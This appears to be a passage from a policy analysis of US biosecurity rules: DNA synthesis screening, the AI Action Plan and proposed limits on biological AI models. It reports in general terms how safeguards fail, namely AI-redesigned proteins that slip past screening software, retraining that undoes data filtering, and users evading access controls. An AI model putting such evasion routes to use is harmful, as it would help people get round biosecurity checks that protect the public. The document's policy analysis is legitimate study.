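| Keep the 2024 rules on DNA screening | Both | A screening requirement, with enforcement in place of attestation |
| Have the government's AI testing body work on biological risks | Both | National-security evaluations led by CAISI |
| Invest in data and computing power | Hopkins and colleagues | Support for datasets, shared computing and automated laboratories |
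| Train people in both AI and biology | Hopkins and colleagues | Recruitment of AI researchers, without mention of biology |
| Promote AI safety and DNA screening abroad | Carter and Teran | A sentence on working with allies on screening, but no action |
| Issue guidance on research with biological AI models | Hopkins and colleagues | Nothing |
| Fund research on guardrails for biological AI models | Carter and Teran | Nothing specific to biology |

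The White House went further on screening than the Johns Hopkins centre had asked. In March 2025, the status of the Biden rules was uncertain because Trump had revoked the order behind them. The centre and its colleagues wanted the administration to reaffirm those rules, which relied on suppliers' own attestations, and to give everyone a little more time to comply.

The submissions don't deserve all the credit for the screening requirement. The Hopkins guide calls it one of the centre's main recommendations, but also notes that it mirrors Executive Order 14292, which Trump signed in May 2025 and which deals largely with dangerous laboratory research. That order already demanded enforcement, and it renewed a funding condition from Biden's order on AI. So in July the White House was repeating a commitment it had made two months earlier. This shows that race framing did not displace an existing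 biosecurity rule, but it is weaker evidence about whether a new one could have been added.

Both submissions appealed to competitiveness. Hopkins and colleagues repeatedly used the phrase "global AI dominance." They agreed that the government should avoid excessive regulation, and argued that an AI-enabled attack or a loss of public trust could set American companies back. They noted that the American DNA suppliers that screen orders are market leaders, but this doesn't show that screening helps a company succeed, since large companies can more easily afford it. Carter and Teran made a better economic argument, that international screening would keep foreign suppliers from undercutting American ones by skipping the checks.

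The submissions used this language both for the requests that the White House accepted and for those it didn't, so the language can't explain which ones succeeded. A simpler explanation is that officials accepted requests for things the government was already doing. Screening rules already existed, as did CAISI, under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, but the government had barely begun work on biological AI models.

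The race may not explain why the plan left out biological AI models. Neither of the failed requests was for a binding limit. The guidance that Hopkins and colleagues wanted would have extended a 2024 policy on risky research to work done on computers. Trump had ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace that policy, so there was little point in extending it in July.

The plan's omission of the NTI request is harder to explain. Research on guardrails would have cost AI companies nothing, and the plan already supports research on understanding and controlling AI systems in general. The drafters probably knew about biological AI models, since Ball called systems such as Evo "narrow superintelligences" in an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Perhaps officials thought that any mention of guardrails for these models would clash with the plan's message. But reducing 10,000 comments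 to 23 pages would also have meant leaving out many cheap and sensible ideas. No public document shows an official rejecting the request because of China.

Race framing may also have discouraged calls for restrictions. Organisations that worry a great deal about biological AI models asked the government for guidance and research on them, but not for limits on their release. They may have judged that an administration seeking dominance would ignore anything stronger. They may also have thought that the science of testing these models was too immature to support a rule, and Carter and Teran did describe the available methods as underdeveloped.

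### Praise and criticism

AI safety groups and Marc Andreessen usually disagree, but Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* reported that both approved of the plan. Andreessen's investment firm had paid for the China-themed campaign against California's SB 1047. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards, called the plan "cautiously promising". The biosecurity section surprised many observers. Some of the praise reflected low expectations, since the Transformer article's writer had expected the plan not to mention AI's risks at all.

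Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Transformer that people liked the plan because it recognised that "safety and innovation aren't conflicting values". That fairly describes its measures, which all place little burden on AI developers. But the plan does not address cases where the two values do conflict, such as a useful biological model that would be dangerous to publish, so Andreessen's approval is unsurprising.

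Critics mostly objected to what the plan left out. Axios described it as a green light for industry to move as fast as it liked in the name of global competition. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, said the plan should have addressed the risk of losing control of AI systems. Transformer pointed out that better evaluations are useful only if companies use them, and that companies were still free not to. It also warned that some of the promised research might not be seriously pursued.

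### What happened next

Trump's May 2025 order required revised screening rules by 1 August 2025, but the federal government did not issue its screening policy until November 2026.

It is less clear what became of data sharing between suppliers. Hopkins expected a proper system to need money from Congress. Transformer's later article *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* still listed central detection of split orders among the improvements to be made. It warned that the United States was not on track to improve screening enough before high-risk AI models become widely available.

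Evaluations were the easiest item to carry out because CAISI already had voluntary testing agreements with leading developers. In September 2025, CAISI published a study of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the plan had called for. The study mostly compared their performance, cost, security flaws and political censorship with those of American models, so it served the race with China at least as much as it protected against attacks.

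A shortage of staff is at least as plausible an explanation for the delay in the screening rules as the administration caring more about racing than about biosecurity. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a news report from the Philadelphia Inquirer, describes a White House biosecurity team that had grown to as many as 30 people by the end of Biden's term. That number comes from three anonymous former officials, all of whom had worked for Biden and two of whom had also worked for Trump. Cuts early in Trump's second term removed much of the team's expertise, and by August 2026 the White House was trying to rebuild it. Such cuts can weaken a biosecurity rule even if nobody in government objects to it.

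The plan's ideas for promoting biological AI had not all moved quickly either. An August 2026 newsletter from the congressional biotechnology commission, NSCEB (2026), included among pending bills one on standards for AI-ready biological data and another for a "Living Library", which resembles the plan's sequencing programme. The same list included the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, so Congress was still considering bills both to promote biological AI and to protect against its misuse.

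Ball had left the government and wanted more than the plan had offered. The Foundation for American Innovation's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, which it lists among Ball's articles, asks Congress to require screening by law. A legal requirement could cover buyers who receive no federal money. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the letter.

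### Later White House strategies

The White House still combined racing with biosecurity in 2026, but the relationship between the two changed. In July, Kratsios published a report on the future of American science. The White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026) quotes him as saying that the report "positions the United States to lead the AI-driven scientific revolution", which continues the plan's case for AI in science.

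The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), released in August, has much more about biological weapons. *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (Willrich, 2026) notes that the strategy stresses leadership in new technologies and warns of losing the advantage to China. The strategy also lists biological weapons among the main threats to the American homeland, alongside missiles, cyberattacks and others. It calls for AI that can help detect new pathogens and for faster delivery of treatments after an outbreak.

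The 2025 plan treated biosecurity as a separate concern with its own small remedy, whereas the 2026 strategy makes leadership in biotechnology part of the remedy. The White House argues that the United States must lead in biotechnology partly to help counter biological weapons. It concedes that new technologies may create new threats, but says the response "cannot mean halting technological progress". Instead, it argues, the country should lead so that a breakthrough elsewhere doesn't take it by surprise.

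This argument is harder for supporters of limits to answer than a simple appeal to winning, because it presents racing itself as a form of protection. It is partly right, since a country that can make vaccines quickly is safer from both states and terrorists. But it doesn't follow that every model should be open or that every limit makes the country less safe. A rule against publishing one model that helps design more transmissible viruses might hinder vaccine researchers very little.

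The strategy also shifts the focus from the plan's malicious actors, who might buy DNA, to an "adversary" that develops engineered bioweapons. A hostile state could avoid commercial suppliers, so surveillance and fast treatments make sense against it. None of the strategy's four main parts mentions DNA screening or biological AI models. Officials may have thought screening belonged elsewhere, since a new federal policy came out three months later.

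Open weights also disappeared. The 24-page White House technology strategy mentions neither open weights nor open-source software development, according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*. This doesn't necessarily mean that policy has changed, because the White House describes its lists of technologies as incomplete. Still, people who want to withhold dangerous models are slightly better off with a strategy for technological competition that doesn't praise open ones.

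The strategy includes one limit on biological data, the Data Security Program, which the Justice Department set up in 2025. It restricts foreign adversaries' access to Americans' genomic and other sensitive data. One reason the White House gives is that foreigners could use such data to train AI. The administration was therefore willing to restrict an input to biological AI when the restriction applied to foreign rivals.

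The strategy also defends restraint between rivals. It argues that "cooperative mutual restraint" in some areas can deny competitors an advantage and save American resources. Its examples include the long-standing ban on biological weapons. The United States would stay ready to respond if others broke the agreement. This is close to the reasoning behind Nixon's 1969 decision, but with more emphasis on what the other side does. The White House wants agencies to keep assessing where such restraint would serve American interests, and the strategy does not rule out biological AI models as one of those areas.

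## Did security arguments win the DNA synthesis screening rules?

DNA synthesis screening is the strongest case for the idea that security arguments get biosecurity rules adopted. Its supporters have warned about terrorists for more than twenty years, and the United States now requires it in federally funded research, under a president who dislikes regulation. But for most of that time the same warnings produced only voluntary guidance, which counts against the idea.

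### Two decades of voluntary checks

In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook in New York reported that they had built a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA, with no live virus to start from. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces what industry and government did next. The DNA supplier Blue Heron helped test software that compared orders with the genomes of dangerous pathogens. In 2004, Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. In 2006, a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to buy a short fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London.

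That December, a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended much of what eventually became policy. It wanted mandatory common standards for screening and federal funding tied to the use of suppliers that met them. A group of federal agencies took up the question in 2007 and chose voluntary guidelines instead. Guidelines would be easier to update as the science changed, and the government would not have to build a regulatory system to enforce them.

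The US Department of Health and Human Services published draft screening guidance in 2009 and a final version in 2010. In the draft, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), officials said they wanted to reduce the risk of "individuals with ill intent" exploiting the trade in synthetic DNA. This threat framing came only eight years after someone mailed anthrax to senators and journalists. Yet the agencies did not want to regulate the companies that might sell DNA to terrorists, even though Congress had been willing to punish a terrorist who made smallpox.

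### How advice became a requirement

HHS revised its guidance in October 2023. *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Federal Register, 2023) again referred to people "who may wish to do harm", and compliance remained voluntary. Seventeen days later, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which was meant to make screening a condition of federal research funding.

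The White House published the details in April 2024 as the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (nucleic acids are DNA and RNA). Anyone with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, an office of the health department. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (Cerles, Dingus-Simmons and Casagrande, 2026) describes two stages. From 26 April 2025, suppliers would check sequences of 200 or more nucleotides, the units or "letters" of DNA and RNA. From 13 October 2026, the threshold would fall to 50, and suppliers would also look for short pieces that a customer could join into something dangerous.

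Universities started to comply. Texas A&M University's *Guidance on Purchasing of Synthetic Nucleic Acids or Synthesis Equipment* (2025) required all the university's life scientists to use only compliant suppliers from 26 April, whoever funded their work. Nine days after that date, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the White House science office (OSTP) to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

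The order's screening clause was stricter in principle than the framework. Rutgers' *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids* quotes the order's demand for a "commonsense approach" that would make screening "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable". The order also called for enforcement and for a strategy, due within 180 days, to extend screening to research without federal money. But OSTP missed the 90-day deadline, and for more than a year suppliers and universities had only the old framework, whose standing was doubtful. The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6, came out on 5 November 2026.

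### What NSTM-6 requires

Scientists with federal life-science grants will have to order genes from companies on a public list of certified "Adherent Suppliers". The health department will keep this list with the Department of Agriculture, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, an explainer for research institutions.

The supplier must verify the customer's identity and submit any order of 50 nucleotides or more to a screener, a system that compares the order with known sequences of concern. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) must have already verified that the screener works. If the screener flags an order, it reports the order directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern that it can't resolve. The supplier must keep its records for at least eight years.

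NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains why the new policy is tougher than the 2024 framework. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test screeners and suppliers by posing as a malicious customer. The policy is also stricter on benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. A new machine will have to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from some limited offline use.

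NSTM-6 links compliance to the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the government. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Few research universities could survive that loss of funding in their present form, so they have a strong reason to police their own scientists. The requirements phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027.

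### Who is left out

NSTM-6 does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Cerles and colleagues cite an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier that sells only to private customers can carry on as before. Under the policy, agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no mechanism for achieving this.

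The gap is odd if fear of attackers shaped the policy. A lone terrorist is unlikely to hold a federal research grant, so the rule applies most firmly to customers unlike the person it is meant to stop. It could still stop that person indirectly, because a supplier that wants university business may find it simpler to screen everyone. But the policy's scope follows the limits of presidential power more closely than it follows the threat. The White House can attach conditions to grants by itself but probably needs Congress to regulate private sales.

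Biosecurity experts have found other gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Science article. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones but doesn't require them to. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but worried about orders below the 50-nucleotide threshold.

Specialists disagree about how much the threshold matters. Those whom Cerles and colleagues consulted thought 50 was a sensible compromise, because building a virus from much shorter pieces is very difficult and checking them all would give suppliers too many false alarms. Monrad and colleagues (2026), who work for Sentinel Bio, a funder of screening work, are less confident in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They celebrated NSTM-6 as a big step, but they think recent laboratory techniques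 have made gene-length screening insufficient on its own. They also say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being worthwhile.

The policy could also fail for lack of money. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Drew Endy of Stanford told Science that NIST has a lot to do in a short time with no guarantee of funding. A future president could also revise or scrap the policy.

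### The bills in Congress and the states

A law could cover private buyers and would be harder to undo. In January 2026, senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's summary, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), the bill would give the Commerce Department a year to write rules for everyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or the machines that produce it. Suppliers would have to screen all orders, verify all customers and help to detect orders split between companies, without revealing customers' secrets to competitors. Auditors would test suppliers, and violators would face fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies.

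A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August 2026 and referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither bill had become law when NTI wrote about them on 12 November. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Unless the present Congress acts first, the sponsors would have to start again with new bills. Several earlier bills did not become law, including the Securing Gene Synthesis Act of 2023.

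The states have not filled the gap. Legislators introduced screening bills in New York in January 2025 and in California in February 2026, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists only one state law on the subject, a 2022 California statute that concerns the state's public universities.

### Does the burst of activity show what caused it?

Mehta and Hopkins, both at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, give the fullest explanation of the recent increase in federal action on screening. They count 3 federal actions between 2006 and 2018, and 18 since 2022.

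They explain this with a theory from the political scientist John Kingdon, who argued that policy changes when three separate streams meet: people recognise a problem, a workable solution is ready, and the politics are favourable. For screening, the reconstruction of old viruses, the COVID-19 pandemic and advances in AI made the problem more obvious. The solution matured over years of voluntary practice. The politics improved because suppliers supported regulation and American intelligence agencies began to say publicly that other countries had biological weapons programmes.

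This description is reasonable, but it doesn't show which cause was necessary. We can't tell from Kingdon's theory whether the framework would still exist if COVID had never happened or if suppliers had opposed the rules. Almost any successful policy would also be easy to describe this way after the fact.

The count also gives a senator's bill that never got a vote the same weight as an executive order. I sorted the 18 actions in the table into five bills, three executive orders, two letters, one binding framework, and seven strategies, reports and other publications. The count leaves out relevant items, including the revised HHS guidance of 2023 and the AI Action Plan. It is good evidence that more people in Washington were paying attention to screening, but only weak evidence that the government was getting stricter.

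Of the 18 actions in their table, 14 came before Trump returned to office in January 2025, and 17 came before the AI Action Plan that July. The most important, the 2024 framework, was already in place when the White House began to describe AI policy as a race for dominance. Race framing therefore can't have produced the original requirement, although it might have helped or hindered what came later.

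### The arguments advocates used

Supporters of screening have used threat framing, race framing and appeals to industry's interests, often in the same document. Scott Weathers of Americans for Responsible Innovation used all three in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), written while the White House was rewriting the framework. Weathers praised Trump's order for putting "America First" and promised that better screening would harness "American AI supremacy". Anemone Franz also used all three in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* (2026), an opinion piece for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Franz presented screening as part of American leadership in biotechnology.

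Others were more restrained. *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), by staff at the congressional biotechnology commission (NSCEB), discussed both misuse and competitiveness. The open letter of June 2026, which GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reprints in full, warned about "bad actors" and did not mention China. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, its signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American companies that make DNA.

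| Advocate | Stopping an attack | Staying ahead of rivals | Industry interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weathers, writing to the White House | "more difficult for bad actors" | "America maintains its biotechnology edge" | "responsible businesses are not undercut" |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, on S. 3741 | "a pandemic worse than Covid-19" | None | "level the playing field" |
| Franz, American Enterprise Institute | "bad actors might exploit these advances" | "at the forefront of global innovation" | "an uneven playing field" |
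| NSCEB staff | "guard against threats of misuse" | "promoting economic competitiveness" | None |
| Sponsors of S. 3741, in the title of their press release | "Federal Biotech Security Framework" | None | None |
| Open letter, reprinted by GEN | "a bad actor could cause outsized harm" | None | "a patchwork of conflicting laws" |

Everyone in the table makes security arguments, so those arguments can't explain why some efforts succeeded and others failed. Talk of a race with China varies more and seems to depend on the reader. Weathers used plenty of it in a letter to Trump's officials. Six months later, the same organisation left it out when writing about a bill sponsored by a Republican and a Democrat. The race language in the letter looks like politeness towards an administration that likes to talk about winning. It probably did little to persuade anyone, since Trump had ordered stricter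 screening two months before Weathers wrote.

China does appear in the argument, but as a source of danger, so this is still threat framing. Mehta and Hopkins describe how federal agents' discovery of an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas, run by Chinese nationals, led to calls for tighter biosecurity. They also cite a Fox News video whose title describes Cotton as warning of China's "bio-threat".

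However, fear of hostile governments is a poor argument for screening, because a state can make its own DNA. The NSCEB staff expected screening to catch mostly accidental orders and less skilled attackers. If intelligence reports about foreign weapons programmes helped create the political momentum, as Mehta and Hopkins suggest, officials were partly responding to a threat the rule does little to address.

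### Did industry or AI matter more?

Companies that screen have an interest in making their competitors do the same, because a supplier that skips the checks can undercut them. Cerles and colleagues put the cost of screening at about $15 per order, and it has stayed fairly constant while DNA has become cheaper. That would be 5% of the price of a $300 order, but 20% of the price of a $75 order. Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo, two American companies, have endorsed screening bills.

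Industry support surely made the rule easier to adopt. But suppliers had wanted predictable regulation since 2006, when seven of them formed a consortium partly to lobby for it. They waited 18 years for a binding framework. They also disagreed among themselves. In 2009 two of the largest proposed a faster and cheaper check that left out human review, then withdrew it after criticism. Suppliers may have become more united over time, which would help explain why regulation became possible, but not why it happened in 2023.

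AI explains the timing better. The health department's guidance was voluntary on 13 October 2023, and by the end of the month a presidential order on AI had called for a requirement. Officials must have been working on both documents for some time, so the change was less sudden than it looks, but they still chose to put the requirement in an AI order. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key policies* describes the resulting framework as a way "to help manage the risks of AI".

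The AI explanation has weaknesses too. HHS had begun to revise its guidance by 2022, and three of the 18 actions in Mehta and Hopkins's table predate ChatGPT's release that November. The open letter also states that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". But AI companies and worries about AI made the letter newsworthy. Three weeks later, the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff quoted its warning to the director of OSTP in a letter about the safety of AI and synthetic DNA (Ossoff 2026).

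The AI explanation is in one sense a security explanation, since people worried about AI because it might help attackers. But it challenges the idea that clever framing made the difference. Advocates had been describing the threat in much the same words since 2009, and officials acted when the threat itself seemed to have grown. Most likely, officials turned an old security argument, which industry had already accepted, into a rule when AI made it urgent. Security arguments were probably necessary, because it is hard to imagine the government threatening universities with the loss of all their funding just to promote good laboratory practice. But they were not sufficient, or the advisory board would have got its way in 2007.

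Congress has not passed the screening bills so far, which also suggests that security arguments work best when officials can act without a vote. S. 3741 remains unpassed despite its bipartisan sponsors, support from suppliers and the frightening threat it addresses. But Congress passes very few bills of any kind, so this doesn't show that legislators reject the security argument.

### Did the change of administration cost more than the framing gained?

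Biden's framework would have made screening orders of 200 nucleotides or more a condition of funding in April 2025 and lowered the threshold to 50 nucleotides in October 2026. NSTM-6 does not take full effect until October 2027. On paper, the change of administration therefore delayed the first requirement by up to two and a half years and the stricter one by about a year.

The practical loss is probably smaller. The largest suppliers were screening anyway, and some universities had already told their scientists to buy from them. Biden's framework might also have worked badly, because suppliers only had to attest that they followed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation says investigators testing the system found several American companies willing to post fragments of dangerous viruses to home addresses without asking questions. The new policy should be much better at catching such companies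 if NIST gets the money to test them. Whether a stronger rule in 2027 is better than a weaker one in 2025 depends on whether anybody misuses synthetic DNA in between.

There is little sign that competition with China caused the delay. Mehta and Hopkins call the change of administration a setback because Trump revoked the order on which the framework was based, and they also blame staff and budget cuts at the health department. Cuts to the White House's own biosecurity team meant that at times nobody there worked solely on the subject, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which relays a Washington Post investigation. A White House official replied that the administration had been developing policy for over a year and wanted to strengthen Biden's approach, which the official called limited. That may be true, but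 it is harder to improve a policy quickly without dedicated staff.

Security framing may have helped the screening rules survive. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, including its requirement that developers of some biological AI models report to the government. In May he brought back the screening condition but not the reporting requirement. Supporters had justified both as protection against attacks, so that justification can't explain why only screening returned. Screening had nearly two decades of practice and industry support behind it, while the reporting requirement was new, covered almost no models, and applied to AI developers. The outcome is consistent with race framing having protected models from regulation, but also with officials having kept a useful rule and dropped a useless one.

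### Why screening is easier to combine with racing

Screening puts almost no burden on AI companies, so their chief executives could sign the open letter without changing how they build or release models. GEN described screening as "both pro-AI and pro-safety". AI companies may also have reason to prefer checks on other companies' products. Their support is still useful, but we can't infer from it whether they would accept limits on their own.

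American companies also stand to gain from screening rules. Mehta and Hopkins say that nearly all the firms selling screening services are American, and they hope that strict domestic rules will create an export industry, as happened with drug testing. The Republican senator Todd Young went further at an event described in NTI's *Congress Must Act to Secure U.S. Biotechnology*, saying that biosecurity "can accelerate the next century of American innovation". It is much harder to argue that a rule against publishing a model would do the same.

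The usual race argument against limits on models also applies to DNA screening, and the NSCEB staff made it, warning that an American law on its own "could simply drive customers and providers towards countries without screening regulations". But for DNA the argument has a good answer, because suppliers want to sell to Americans, who buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. A Chinese company that wants to supply a federally funded American laboratory will have to meet the same standards as an American one. Franz argues that universal screening would therefore protect domestic companies, since competitors that refused to comply would lose access to their largest market.

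Mehta and Hopkins think that rules covering the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. NSTM-6 will reach less far. They cite an estimate that three quarters of American life-science research is federally funded. If the same were true of DNA purchases, the policy would directly cover 23–30% of the world market, and the real figure is probably lower because drug companies buy so much. Gronvall is also right that the policy has no force abroad. A laboratory in another country can still buy from a supplier that has no American customers and no interest in screening. (Some large Chinese suppliers already say that they screen.)

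The government has no comparable hold over foreign AI models. A Chinese developer that gives its model away does not need American customers, so threatening to exclude it from the American market would achieve little.

Rivalry with China has produced a different kind of rule about DNA. A December 2025 law (Counsel Stack, *50 U.S.C. § 3334e–1*) requires the director of national intelligence to set a policy that keeps intelligence agencies from contracting with certain Chinese biotechnology suppliers for products made with synthetic DNA. This approach judges suppliers by where they come from, whereas NSTM-6 judges them by whether they screen. A Chinese company that screens carefully could therefore meet the NSTM-6 standard and still be excluded under the law, while an American company that fails the standard could remain eligible. Excluding Chinese suppliers may protect sensitive information,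 but it doesn't stop an American company from selling a dangerous sequence to a customer it hasn't vetted.

Limits on models are still needed even with screening. Franz describes a Microsoft-led study in which AI tools redesigned dangerous proteins so that suppliers' software failed to recognise them. After the developers updated the software, it still missed about 3%. Screening can keep improving, and NIST is working on tests based on what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. But as biological AI models get better at disguising dangerous proteins, screening will depend more on who can use those models.

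## What limits on biological AI models have been proposed, and what became of them?

By December 2026, no federal or state law in the United States limited how anyone could train, release or use a biological AI model. Specialists had proposed leaving dangerous data out of training, controlling access to the data, checking who uses the models, and testing models before release. For almost fifteen months, a presidential order required companies to tell the government about the largest models. A few developers adopted limits voluntarily, but most did not.

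### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Evo 2 learns by predicting the next letter in a stretch of DNA, so it does badly on the viruses that Arc Institute left out of its training data. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues found no correlation between Evo 2's scores for mutations in human virus proteins and how well the mutated proteins worked. They then published the weights, code and training data.

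EvolutionaryScale similarly limited the training data for the downloadable version of ESM3, its protein model. According to *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper about a different model, the company left out viral sequences and "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates most tightly.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested how well this kind of filter works and how easily it can be undone. They trained protein models of several sizes, each with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at tasks on viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on other tasks. But further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost ability at little cost.

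A filter may therefore stop a casual user of an open model, but not a competent group that can get the missing data. It does have a political advantage, because it barely affects a model's work on non-viral proteins and so would do little to weaken the United States in a competition over enzymes or most drugs.

### Controlling the data instead

If public data can undo a filter, another option is to stop publishing the most dangerous data, as *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposed in Science. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group, gives the details.

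One proposal would sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The great majority would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Level 1 would cover the basic sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, and users would have to register and accept some monitoring. The higher levels would cover data that link a virus's genes to what it does, such as how easily it spreads or evades immunity. At levels 3 and 4, scientists would have to run their code on a secure computing system that holds the data, and they could not take away the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous material.

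Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would bind private laboratories as well as federally funded ones. Scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them. The restrictions would lift for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing matters most. Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that data controls could make it safer to release models openly, since an attacker would have less data to retrain them with.

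The proposal covers only newly created data, so data already online would stay there. It also assumes that a dangerous model needs data on both the sequences of viruses and what those viruses do. The proposal acknowledges that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and says its levels would need revision if that approach generalises.

More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls in principle after a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, the 1975 meeting where biologists drew up safety rules for genetic engineering. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) overstates their support by reporting that they endorsed the framework itself. Congress has not created the board. The White House has begun the Genesis Mission, which aims to train AI on massive scientific datasets, but that doesn't rule out protecting a small part of the data.

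### Checking the users

NTI has proposed managing access to the models themselves. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) divides tools into four levels of risk and would allow full release only at the lowest. At the other levels, users would have to show that they were legitimate, with stricter checks for riskier tools.

A developer could apply lighter checks if it kept the model on its own servers and let people send it requests. Because users would never hold the weights, they could not remove the safeguards, and the developer could monitor what they did. Google DeepMind already does something like this with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use it online, but only academic and other noncommercial users can download the weights. The online version also blocks predictions for certain viral proteins, according to *Protein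 Set Transformer*.

EBRC objected that academic groups can't afford to run such a system. Carter and Butchello answer that funders should provide free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. This is sensible, but somebody has to pay for it, and the framework is entirely voluntary. So far, only 3.8% of the models in Epoch AI's survey are available solely through a developer's servers.

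Managed access can also fail. The Frontier Model Forum warns that general-purpose models may help people replicate restricted biological tools or get around their safeguards. Anthropic runs its models on servers and checks for misuse. It still concluded, from the five cases it disclosed in September 2026, that researchers associated with "state actors of concern" routinely evade its access controls (Bettelheim and Owens (2026), *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). But Anthropic could see those users and cut them off, and the developer of a downloaded model could not.

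### Testing before release

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments and developers agree on standard tests, starting with tests for abilities that could help someone cause a pandemic. Most existing tests measure how much a chatbot helps a person, and testers can't question a protein model the same way.

*The time window before biological AI spreads* argues for testing a model between its completion and release, while the developer can still decide not to release it. Testers would also have to allow for what the model might learn from extra data later, because a filtered model could pass a test and then fail it a month later if someone else retrained it.

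At present, developers mostly judge the risk of their own models. The developers of Protein Set Transformer, an academic model of viruses, considered its risk low partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale using biologically induced sparse attention* describes two other models whose training data include human pathogens. Their developers also considered the risk fairly low, because the models analyse sequences and do not write new ones. Both arguments are reasonable and may well be right. But both groups included human viruses in their training data, which Arc chose not to do, and neither needed approval from an outside body.

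Congress has considered compulsory testing, though mainly for general-purpose models. In December 2024 the Republican senator Mitt Romney and colleagues from both parties introduced a bill to create an office that would review the most powerful models for biological and other catastrophic risks. It expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to have the Energy Department test advanced models before release. It has not become law either. Bettelheim and Owens report increasing calls to replace the voluntary consultations between AI companies and federal officials with government review.

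### The reporting rule of 2023

The Biden administration came closest to a binding rule for biological AI models. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of safety tests, but the order did not restrict what they could build or release.

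The table shows where that threshold fell. The training-run figures are estimates based on a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each unit of training data.

| Rule or training run | Operations |
|---|---|
| ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters, as Maiwald and colleagues trained it | 6 × 10²¹ |
| 2023 threshold for biological models | 10²³ |
| Evo 2, largest version | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| 2023 threshold for other models | 10²⁶ |

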